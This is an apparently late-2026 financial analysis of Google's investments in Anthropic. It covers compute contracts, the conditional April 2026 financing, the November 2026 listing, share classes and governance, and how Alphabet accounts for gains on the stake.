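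Anthropic's revenue figures somewhat overstate what it has to spend. When a business buys Claude through Google's or Amazon's cloud, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, including the cloud company's share, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. If cloud companies kept 20% of the price on half of Anthropic's sales, computing would have cost about 65 cents per dollar Anthropic received in the third quarter, instead of 58. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also customers, so some of Anthropic's revenue comes from its investors.

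Less than a third of the computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on running Claude for customers, and most of the rest went on research and development. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, which is more than the whole bill and probably includes salaries and other research costs.) Customers are paying enough to fund this research, but this does not show that the models it produces will sell.

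Anthropic's payments will be harder to cover over the next year. The $69.8 billion due by September 2027 is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. To keep these payments at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $120 billion in revenue over those twelve months, or growth of roughly 24% a quarter. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, so this is possible even if growth halves, but computing costs grew by 77%.

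Anthropic could also cover a shortfall with its $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments. Much of that came from recent share sales, so Anthropic would again be paying suppliers with investors' money. Most of that money would not be Google's, because Google has invested only a little over $13 billion in total.

### From investor to supplier

Google's $1 billion investment of January 2025 was large compared with what Anthropic was then buying from Google. Anthropic would have taken sixteen months to spend that much on Google's cloud at the average rate of the 2023 contract, compared with about three weeks at the average rate of the 2026 contract.

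| | Early 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's total investment in Anthropic | More than $3 billion | More than $13 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google's cloud | At least $3 billion | $121.3 billion |
| Investment per dollar of commitment | About $1 | About 11 cents |

In early 2025, Google's investments in Anthropic could have paid for roughly everything Anthropic had publicly committed to buy from Google's cloud. They now cover about a ninth of the contract's minimum. Even if Google invests the full $40 billion it discussed in 2026, they will cover only about 35%. Most of the money for the contract must come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

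The chips that Google sells or rents to Anthropic under long contracts are also unavailable to its own Gemini developers. Kan and colleagues estimated that direct sales to Anthropic would take more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between July 2026 and the end of 2027, in addition to the chips Anthropic rents. They argued in August 2026 that Google had sacrificed Gemini's future for cloud revenue and had no chance of leading the field again. That forecast looked wrong by October, when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among AI models.

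## The commitment of up to $40 billion in April 2026

Bloomberg reported that Anthropic announced on 24 April 2026 that Google would invest $10 billion in cash at a $350 billion valuation, and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets. Google also agreed to supply more computing capacity. By the end of June, Google had probably paid $20 billion of the $40 billion.

### The price

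The $350 billion figure comes from Anthropic's previous funding round. GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, announced on 12 February that it had led a $30 billion round with the investment firm Coatue, at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. Subtracting the $30 billion gives the pre-money valuation of $350 billion, which is based on the same share price.

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had 3.5 billion shares before the February round and sold new ones at $100 each. The existing shares were then worth $350 billion. Investors paid $30 billion for another 300 million shares, so Anthropic ended up with 3.8 billion shares worth $380 billion.

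Google paid $10 billion for non-voting preferred shares called Series G-2. The February round was Series G, which suggests that Google paid the February price. At that price, Google would have received 100 million shares in the example, or about 2.5% of Anthropic after Amazon had bought 50 million on similar terms. If $350 billion was instead the value of the whole company in April, including the money raised in February, Google paid about 8% less per share and received about 2.8% of the company.

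Either price was low by late April. Other investors were by then interested in buying at valuations above $800 billion, according to Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more*. On 28 May Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round, Series H, at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The pre-money valuation of $900 billion works out at about $228 a share in the example, so Google's $10 billion of shares would have been worth about $23 billion five weeks after the announcement. (This ignores any other shares that Anthropic issued in between.)

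Timing is the simplest explanation for the low price. According to Zinner, Google and Anthropic signed their agreement in March, only weeks after the February price was set. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $14 billion in February, and Augment cites a company figure of $47 billion a few months later. The May valuation was about 21 times annualised revenue, compared with 27 times in February. Google may also have received a good price because Anthropic needed its chips, but neither company has said so.

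### What unlocks the rest

Anthropic published the financing agreement with its registration statement in October 2026. By then the agreement allowed Anthropic to request up to $20 billion more from Google until December 2030. Access to this money depends on conditions in certain computing contracts with third parties and on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months. Google can defer the money that depends on revenue. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past.

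The targets are secret. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the revenue figures in Google's agreement, the amounts of computing capacity in Amazon's, and several of the prices at which financing converts into shares. US securities rules let a company withhold such details if it treats them as confidential and they are not material to investors. Without the revenue figures, outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic's sales would have to fall short before Google could delay a payment.

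A twelve-month total responds more slowly to changes in sales than annualised revenue does. If quarterly sales stayed at their third-quarter 2026 level of $17.0 billion, the twelve-month total would keep rising until June 2027, when it would reach $68 billion. Anthropic could therefore meet a rising target for some time after its sales stopped growing.

Google receives either shares or notes in return for later payments. The agreement limits its stake to 14.99%, and any financing that would take it above the limit remains an interest-free note. This looks like the 15% ceiling that Data Center Dynamics reported in 2025, with the addition that Google can waive it. If Google could also waive the earlier ceiling, that ceiling did little to protect Anthropic from a larger Google stake.

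Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock, the non-voting shares held by strategic partners, when Anthropic went public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) explains that Google would pay the same price as public investors and that its purchase would reduce the financing Anthropic could later request. A $4 billion purchase, for example, would lower the limit from $20 billion to $16 billion.

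The option therefore changed when and how Google might pay, but not the maximum it could owe. Google gained a guaranteed chance to buy at the listing, though at no discount. Anthropic would receive that part of the money at once, without having to meet any targets. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google used the whole option in November, which left $10 billion of conditional financing.

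### How much Google had paid by June

Alphabet's accounts help trace the payments, although they don't name Anthropic. In its filing for June 2026, Alphabet (2026) reported a $20.0 billion commitment to a private company, payable in stages through 2030 as the company meets "operational and financial milestones". The amount and final year match Anthropic's agreement. The commitment had been $30 billion at the end of March, according to 董's *史上最赚钱的投资之一！谷歌对Anthropic持股价值已飙升至1240亿美元*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting.

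The $10 billion fall has two possible explanations. The $30 billion may have included Google's purchase of Series G-2 shares, which Google then paid for during the quarter. In that case, Google had promised only $30 billion in total and had paid $10 billion. Alternatively, the $30 billion may have been the conditional part of a $40 billion promise, and Google had paid $10 billion of it on top of the $10 billion for the Series G-2 shares.

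The May funding round supports the second explanation. According to Augment, it included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised. Amazon's accounts show that it invested $5 billion in the round, which leaves $10 billion, exactly the amount by which Google's commitment fell. This is not conclusive, because Microsoft also invests in Anthropic and could have supplied some of the $10 billion. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts Google's total investment before the listing at about $23 billion, which equals the roughly $3 billion it had invested by March 2025 plus two payments of $10 billion.

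Anthropic had not drawn any of the remaining $20 billion by 30 June. Buying shares at the listing reduces the facility without counting as a draw. If buying shares in a funding round does the same, the lack of draws fits the second explanation.

| Part of the $40 billion | Amount | Conditions | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series G-2 shares | $10 billion | None reported | Probably the February 2026 price |
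| May 2026 round (inferred) | $10 billion | Unclear | Probably the price of the round |
| Option at the listing | Up to $10 billion | No revenue targets | Listing price |
| Remaining financing | $10 billion to $20 billion, depending on the option | Computing conditions and revenue targets | Not fully disclosed |

A total of $13 billion, which counts only the Series G-2 purchase, is therefore probably $10 billion too low. If the total was $23 billion, the investments before the listing equalled about 19% of Anthropic's $121.3 billion minimum commitment to Google's cloud, rather than 11%.

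The overlap also affects Anthropic's fundraising total. Only $50 billion of the May round was newly committed, so adding the full round to everything Google and Amazon pledged in April would count $15 billion twice. Anthropic raised $110 billion between February and May: $30 billion in February, $15 billion from Google and Amazon in the spring, and $65 billion in May.

Alphabet's filing also gives a clue to the price of the remaining financing. Alphabet recorded the $20 billion commitment as a liability of $457 million, about 2% of its size. A right to buy $20 billion of shares at the February price would have been very valuable in June, because the shares would have been worth about $46 billion at the May price. The small liability suggests that Google had no such right. Either later payments convert at close to the market price, or Anthropic, which decides whether to request the money,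 would not request it at a price that had become too low.

### Amazon's deal of the same week

Amazon announced its own investment a few days before Google's. It paid $5 billion at the same valuation and promised up to $20 billion more, subject to "certain commercial milestones", according to ITPro's *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic*. Amazon put $5 billion of the further $20 billion into the May round, leaving $15 billion.

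Amazon's remaining money becomes available in steps of $5 billion as computing capacity reaches agreed levels, whereas Google's also depends on Anthropic's revenue. Zinner describes Amazon's terms as milestones that Anthropic must meet, while Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes Amazon's deliveries of computing as the trigger. If the second account is right, a delay at Amazon's data centres could hold back both Anthropic's computing and its funding.

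Amazon's ownership limit is 12%, which it too can waive. Because of the limit, Amazon still held $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans that could not convert into shares. When the loans fall due, Amazon can ask for cash or deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial contracts.

By the end of June, Google had overtaken Amazon, with $23 billion invested in Anthropic against Amazon's $18 billion. But Anthropic still called AWS its "primary cloud provider and training partner" in the announcement of the May round that GIC published.

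### What changed since January 2025

| | January 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About $1 billion | $10 billion at once and up to $30 billion later |
| Price | Unknown; the nearest guide is the $61.5 billion valuation of March 2025 | Probably the February 2026 share price for the first $10 billion |
| Share of Anthropic | About 1.6% at the March 2025 price | About 2.5% for the first $10 billion |
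| Conditions | None reported | Revenue targets and computing conditions on later payments |
| Votes | Almost certainly none | None |
| Evidence | Anonymous sources, then court documents | Company announcement, then published contracts with some terms removed |

The first payment in 2026 was ten times larger than the January 2025 investment, but only moderately larger relative to Anthropic's spending on computing. In January 2025, $1 billion would have covered five months of computing at the previous year's rate. In the first half of 2026, $10 billion would have covered just under seven months. The conditional $30 billion had no known equivalent in January 2025.

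In April 2026 the public learned the amounts and the valuation. The month of signing, the type of shares, the deadline and the option on listing shares became public six months later, in the registration statement for the stock market listing. The companies had signed at least three weeks before they announced the deal, and the January 2025 investment may also have been agreed some time before it was reported.

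### What payment on targets does for each side

Paying in stages limits Google's possible losses if Anthropic stops growing. It also reduces Google's possible profit, because a later payment usually buys a smaller share of a company whose value is rising. Google's first $10 billion bought about 2.5% of Anthropic, while the same amount bought about 1% at the May price.

Anthropic has the opposite interest. In the example above, it would have had to issue 300 million new shares to take the whole $30 billion in April at $100 a share, but about 132 million at the May price. Waiting leaves existing shareholders with more of the company, as long as the price keeps rising and Anthropic doesn't need the cash sooner.

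The arrangement gives Anthropic little protection against bad times, though. Revenue targets are easiest to meet when sales are strong, which is also when other investors are usually willing to provide money. If sales fell, Anthropic would need Google's money most, but Google could defer it. Computing milestones suit a developer's needs better, because large bills tend to come with new capacity.

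### Revenue targets and safety

Revenue targets could conflict with Anthropic's public purpose. If Anthropic held back a model to make it safer, it might sell less that year and have to wait for some of Google's money. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may lawfully accept that cost. Google cannot vote to remove them.

There is no public evidence that Google has used the targets in this way. Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any of them has pressured Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns investors about conflicts of interest with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which it calls "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". The warning concerns these companies' combined roles as investors, customers, distributors and competitors, not the revenue targets specifically.

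The targets also became less important as Anthropic raised more money elsewhere. Before the listing, it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than six times what it could still request from Google. Its computing bills are a much stronger reason than the targets to keep sales growing.

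## The November 2026 listing and what the stake became worth

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at $83 each. Google bought $10 billion of non-voting stock at the same price, which brought its holding to 1.77 billion shares worth about $147 billion. About 93% of those shares came from its earlier investments.

### The listing and the private sale

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, gives an expected price of $70 to $78 per share. The next day Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and increased the public offering from 825 million shares to 980 million. Almost all of these shares were new, and the seven co-founders sold the rest, about 3.4 million each.

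Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The shares opened well above $83 and closed that day at around $97, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*. They fell to $88.91 the next day, when technology shares fell generally. The banks managing the sale also used their option to buy another 147 million shares, and the public offering raised $93.5 billion in total. The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX initially raised in summer 2026.

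Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares to seven technology companies. Cape Fear Advisors took the individual amounts from the final prospectus.

| Buyer | Amount paid | Shares received |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30.1 million |
| Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft | $1.0 billion each | 12.0 million each |
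| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6.0 million |

Zinner treats $12.5 billion of the $26 billion as financing that Anthropic had already arranged, because Google was using the option in its April 2026 agreement and AMD's purchase counted towards an earlier promise. Nvidia had agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If its purchase fulfilled that agreement, as Cape Fear Advisors suspects, only $3.5 billion came from commitments that investors did not already know about.

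Google had promised a fixed sum of money, so it received fewer shares as the price rose. At $74, the middle of the expected range, $10 billion would have bought 135 million shares. At the higher price, Google received about 15 million fewer, but the 1.65 billion shares it already owned were worth $15 billion more.

Google held 13.4% of Anthropic's outstanding shares after the two sales, or 13.3% once the banks had bought their extra shares. Both figures are below the 14.99% limit in its financing agreement.

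Google did not sign a lock-up for its new shares. A lock-up is a promise not to sell for a set period after a listing, often six months. But Anthropic did not register the private sale with the SEC, and US rules generally make buyers of unregistered shares wait at least six months before reselling them to the public. Google's older shares may be under a lock-up, as early investors' shares usually are.

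### Who governs Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and only two of them carry a claim on the company's value.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary investors | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
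| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the founders' single share is enough to decide all three. The trust elects the other four, a right it has held since February 2026. It has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. Shareholders cannot replace the trustees, who choose new trustees themselves by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

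Google owns slightly more of Anthropic than the seven co-founders do together. Each founder has between 237 million and 241 million shares, or about 1.67 billion in all, compared with Google's 1.77 billion. The founders can win any general vote, and Google cannot vote on ordinary matters at all. (Delaware law usually gives shareholders a vote on changes to the company's charter that would make their own class of shares worse.)

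Voting shares would therefore add little for Google unless the founders' company gave up its share.

Google's Class N shares give it no vote, but they generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If Google sold its whole holding, the buyers would have roughly 8% of the general vote. This would reduce the voting share of other Class A shareholders, while the founders would keep their 50.1%. A forced sale by Google would therefore threaten Anthropic's governance less than it might at a company where ordinary shares decide who controls the board.

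A quick sale could still lower the share price, because Google owns about 1.6 times as many shares as Anthropic sold in the public offering. But Google would bear much of the loss, so threatening to sell would give it little influence over Anthropic.

Google's influence still comes mainly from its role as a supplier. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its cloud partners might put their own computing needs first or use what they learn about its operations to compete with it. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, said in the week of the listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

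The listing also reduced Google's protection if Anthropic does badly. Google's preferred shares had carried priority, but all of its stock is now Class N common stock, which ranks equally with the shares held by the public. In return, Google can eventually sell its shares on a public market.

### Two valuations of the same company

Some news reports valued Anthropic at $1.1 trillion and others at $1.5 trillion because they applied the same $83 share price to different numbers of shares.

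| Shares counted | Number | Value of Anthropic at $83 | Google's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding, excluding shares held by Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | 12.4 billion | $1.03 trillion | 14.3% |
| All outstanding | 13.2 billion | $1.10 trillion | 13.4% |
| All outstanding, plus shares that Anthropic may have to issue | 18.1 billion | $1.51 trillion | 9.8% |

The highest share count, which investors call fully diluted, includes employees' options and unvested shares, and the shares Amazon would receive for its remaining convertible notes. Google's holding is worth $147 billion on any of the three counts because Google owns a fixed number of shares.

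Mixing the counts produces large errors. For example, 13.4% of $1.5 trillion is $201 billion, which overstates the value of Google's shares by more than a third. In June 2026 Fortune multiplied a stake of about 14% by Anthropic's $965 billion valuation and got $135 billion. That estimate was probably too high for the same reason, since valuations in private funding rounds usually include shares the company has not yet issued.

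### What $1 billion from early 2025 would be worth

If Google's $1 billion investment in January 2025 bought shares at the price of the March 2025 round, those shares were worth about $18 billion at the listing. This estimate uses the fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion, the figure most comparable to the $61.5 billion valuation in March 2025.

At that earlier valuation, $1 billion bought 1.63% of Anthropic (1 ÷ 61.5). If Anthropic had issued no more shares, the stake would have been worth $24.4 billion at the listing, or about 24 times the investment. But each later round reduced the percentage. The table uses the amounts and valuations that SmartAsset lists for the private rounds, and the money Anthropic itself received from the listing and the private sale.

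| Event | New money ÷ valuation afterwards | New investors' share | Percentage left for the original $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 round | — | — | 1.63% |
| September 2025 round | $13 billion ÷ $183 billion | 7.1% | 1.51% |
| February 2026 round | $30 billion ÷ $380 billion | 7.9% | 1.39% |
| May 2026 round | $65 billion ÷ $965 billion | 6.7% | 1.30% |
| November 2026 listing and private sale | $117.6 billion ÷ $1,500 billion | 7.8% | 1.20% |

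Each new percentage is the previous one multiplied by the fraction that existing shareholders kept. For example, they kept 92.9% of the company after the September 2025 round, so the stake fell from 1.63% to 1.51%. The final 1.20% of $1.5 trillion is $17.9 billion.

Adding the $15 billion of shares that Google and Amazon bought in the spring of 2026 lowers the result to about $17 billion. New shares for employees and for companies that Anthropic acquired may have reduced it further. If the March 2025 valuation did not include unissued shares, $1.1 trillion would be the better comparison, and the $1 billion would have become about $13 billion.

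The conversion prices of Amazon's notes provide a check on the $17.9 billion estimate, which implies a share price of about $4.60 in March 2025, adjusted for any later share splits. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 for the notes Amazon received in 2023 and 2024. The higher price, presumably for the 2024 notes, is close to the $4.60 implied for a few months later.

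Google's own conversion price could be quite different. If its $1 billion converted at $5.05, Google received 198 million shares, worth $16.4 billion at the listing. At $2.09, it would have received 478 million shares, worth $39.7 billion. The lower price is more plausible if the January 2025 payment was made under the 2023 note agreement.

Google appears to have earned an average return of about 30 times on the money it had invested by March 2025. The shares it owned before the private sale were worth about $137 billion at $83 a share, and it had paid about $23 billion for them. By the method in the table, about $47 billion of that value came from the $20 billion that Google probably invested in the spring of 2026. The remaining $90 billion came from the roughly $3 billion it had invested by March 2025. An average above 18 is unsurprising, because Google bought its first shares when Anthropic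 was worth only about $3 billion.

For Alphabet, $18 billion is significant but not transformative. It equals about 44% of the company's operating income for the third quarter of 2026.

### How one price rise produces a gain and a loss

Alphabet records a gain when the price of Anthropic's shares rises, even if it sells none. For shares in a private company, US accounting rules let an investor keep the original cost in its accounts until another transaction in the same or similar shares, usually a funding round, establishes a new price. For listed shares, the investor uses the market price at the end of each quarter.

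Anthropic's accounts depend on what the investor holds. Once Anthropic has issued a share, it doesn't revalue that share. But if a convertible note converts into a fixed number of shares, the debt grows with the share price. Suppose the price rises by $10:

| The investor holds | Investor's accounts | Anthropic's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million shares | $1 billion gain | No change |
| A note convertible into 100 million shares, recorded at current value | $1 billion gain | $1 billion loss |
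| The same note, recorded by the investor at amortised cost | No gain before conversion | $1 billion loss |

The loss costs Anthropic no cash, but its other shareholders will own less of a more valuable company when the note converts.

Amazon's notes were probably the main cause of the $72.4 billion charge in Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the notes convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, although the original loans totaled only $6.2 billion. Each $1 rise in the share price therefore adds $1.84 billion to Anthropic's debt, and a rise of about $39 would produce the whole charge.

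Alphabet's gains and Anthropic's losses therefore come from the same rise in price, but to the extent that Google held shares, they are not two sides of one contract. Amazon's notes are closer to that, though the two companies still record the change in different places. Anthropic includes the loss in its net income, while Amazon records the gain in "other comprehensive income", which does not affect its reported profit.

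The listing price may lead to another large charge for Anthropic. At $83 a share, Amazon's notes were worth $152.8 billion, $22.3 billion more than Anthropic had last recorded. The fourth-quarter charge will depend on the share price when some of the notes converted and at the end of December.

### Alphabet's reported profits

Alphabet's private holdings reached about $124 billion at the end of June 2026, most of it in Anthropic. The headline on 董's account of Bloomberg's reporting attributes the whole amount to Google's stake in Anthropic. Lichtenberg puts Alphabet's unrealised gain on the stake at $117 billion. The two amounts are hard to reconcile because they imply that the stake cost only $7 billion, much less than Google had paid. They may refer to different dates, or one may leave out investments that Alphabet records separately.

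It is also unclear how much Anthropic contributed to Alphabet's gains in each quarter. In the second quarter, Alphabet recorded $99 billion of gains on shares, which added $77.1 billion to its profit after tax. On 22 July, Fortune (2026) attributed most of this to Anthropic and SpaceX together but said the split was unclear. Another Fortune (2026) report the next day attributed it mostly to SpaceX.

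The second explanation fits the available figures better. Google owned about 6% of SpaceX at the end of 2025. SpaceX's valuation rose from $400 billion as a private company to $1.77 trillion when it listed in June, an increase worth up to $82 billion to Google. But Alphabet may have recorded part of that in the first quarter, in which case Anthropic could account for more of the second-quarter gain.

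Critics object that such gains make Alphabet's own business look more profitable than it is. Molla, in *Google’s business did great*, described the growth in first-quarter profit as "heavily padded" by $36.9 billion of investment gains. Net income had risen by 81% from a year earlier. Removing the investment results gives a much steadier picture of 2026:

| Quarter of 2026 | Reported net income | Effect of investment gains or losses after tax | Net income without them |
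|---|---|---|---|
| First | $62.6 billion | About +$29 billion | About $34 billion |
| Second | $112.1 billion | +$77.1 billion | $35.0 billion |
| Third | $26.5 billion | −$6.7 billion | $33.2 billion |

The first-quarter effect is estimated using the second quarter's tax rate. Reported profit was more than four times as high in the second quarter as in the third, while profit excluding investments differed by only about 5%.

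The main reply to the critics is that Alphabet follows the accounting rules and publishes the information needed to exclude the gains. It reports operating income, which omits them, and states their effect on profit in its earnings releases. The rules can also reduce reported profit in a quarter when the business does well. In the third quarter, operating income rose by 30% from a year earlier while net income fell by 24%, partly because of a loss on shares that reduced earnings per share by $0.55, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026).

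This is good evidence that Alphabet doesn't hide the gains. Readers who look only at net income can still get the wrong impression, though, and even careful readers can't separate Anthropic's contribution from SpaceX's. Alphabet also couldn't easily turn the whole gain into cash, because selling so many shares would probably lower the price and the profit would be taxable.

Before the listing, critics could also question the price itself, because Google and Amazon invested in the funding rounds that raised the value of their older shares. That argument was never very strong for the May 2026 round, in which $50 billion of the $65 billion was newly committed, and it is weaker now that thousands of investors trade the shares every day.

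Daily trading will, however, make Alphabet's profits more volatile. If Alphabet values its Class N shares at the Class A price, each $1 change in that price will change its pre-tax profit by about $1.8 billion. The fall from about $97 to $88.91 on the second day of trading cut the value of Google's stake by roughly $14 billion, more than a third of Alphabet's operating income for the previous quarter.
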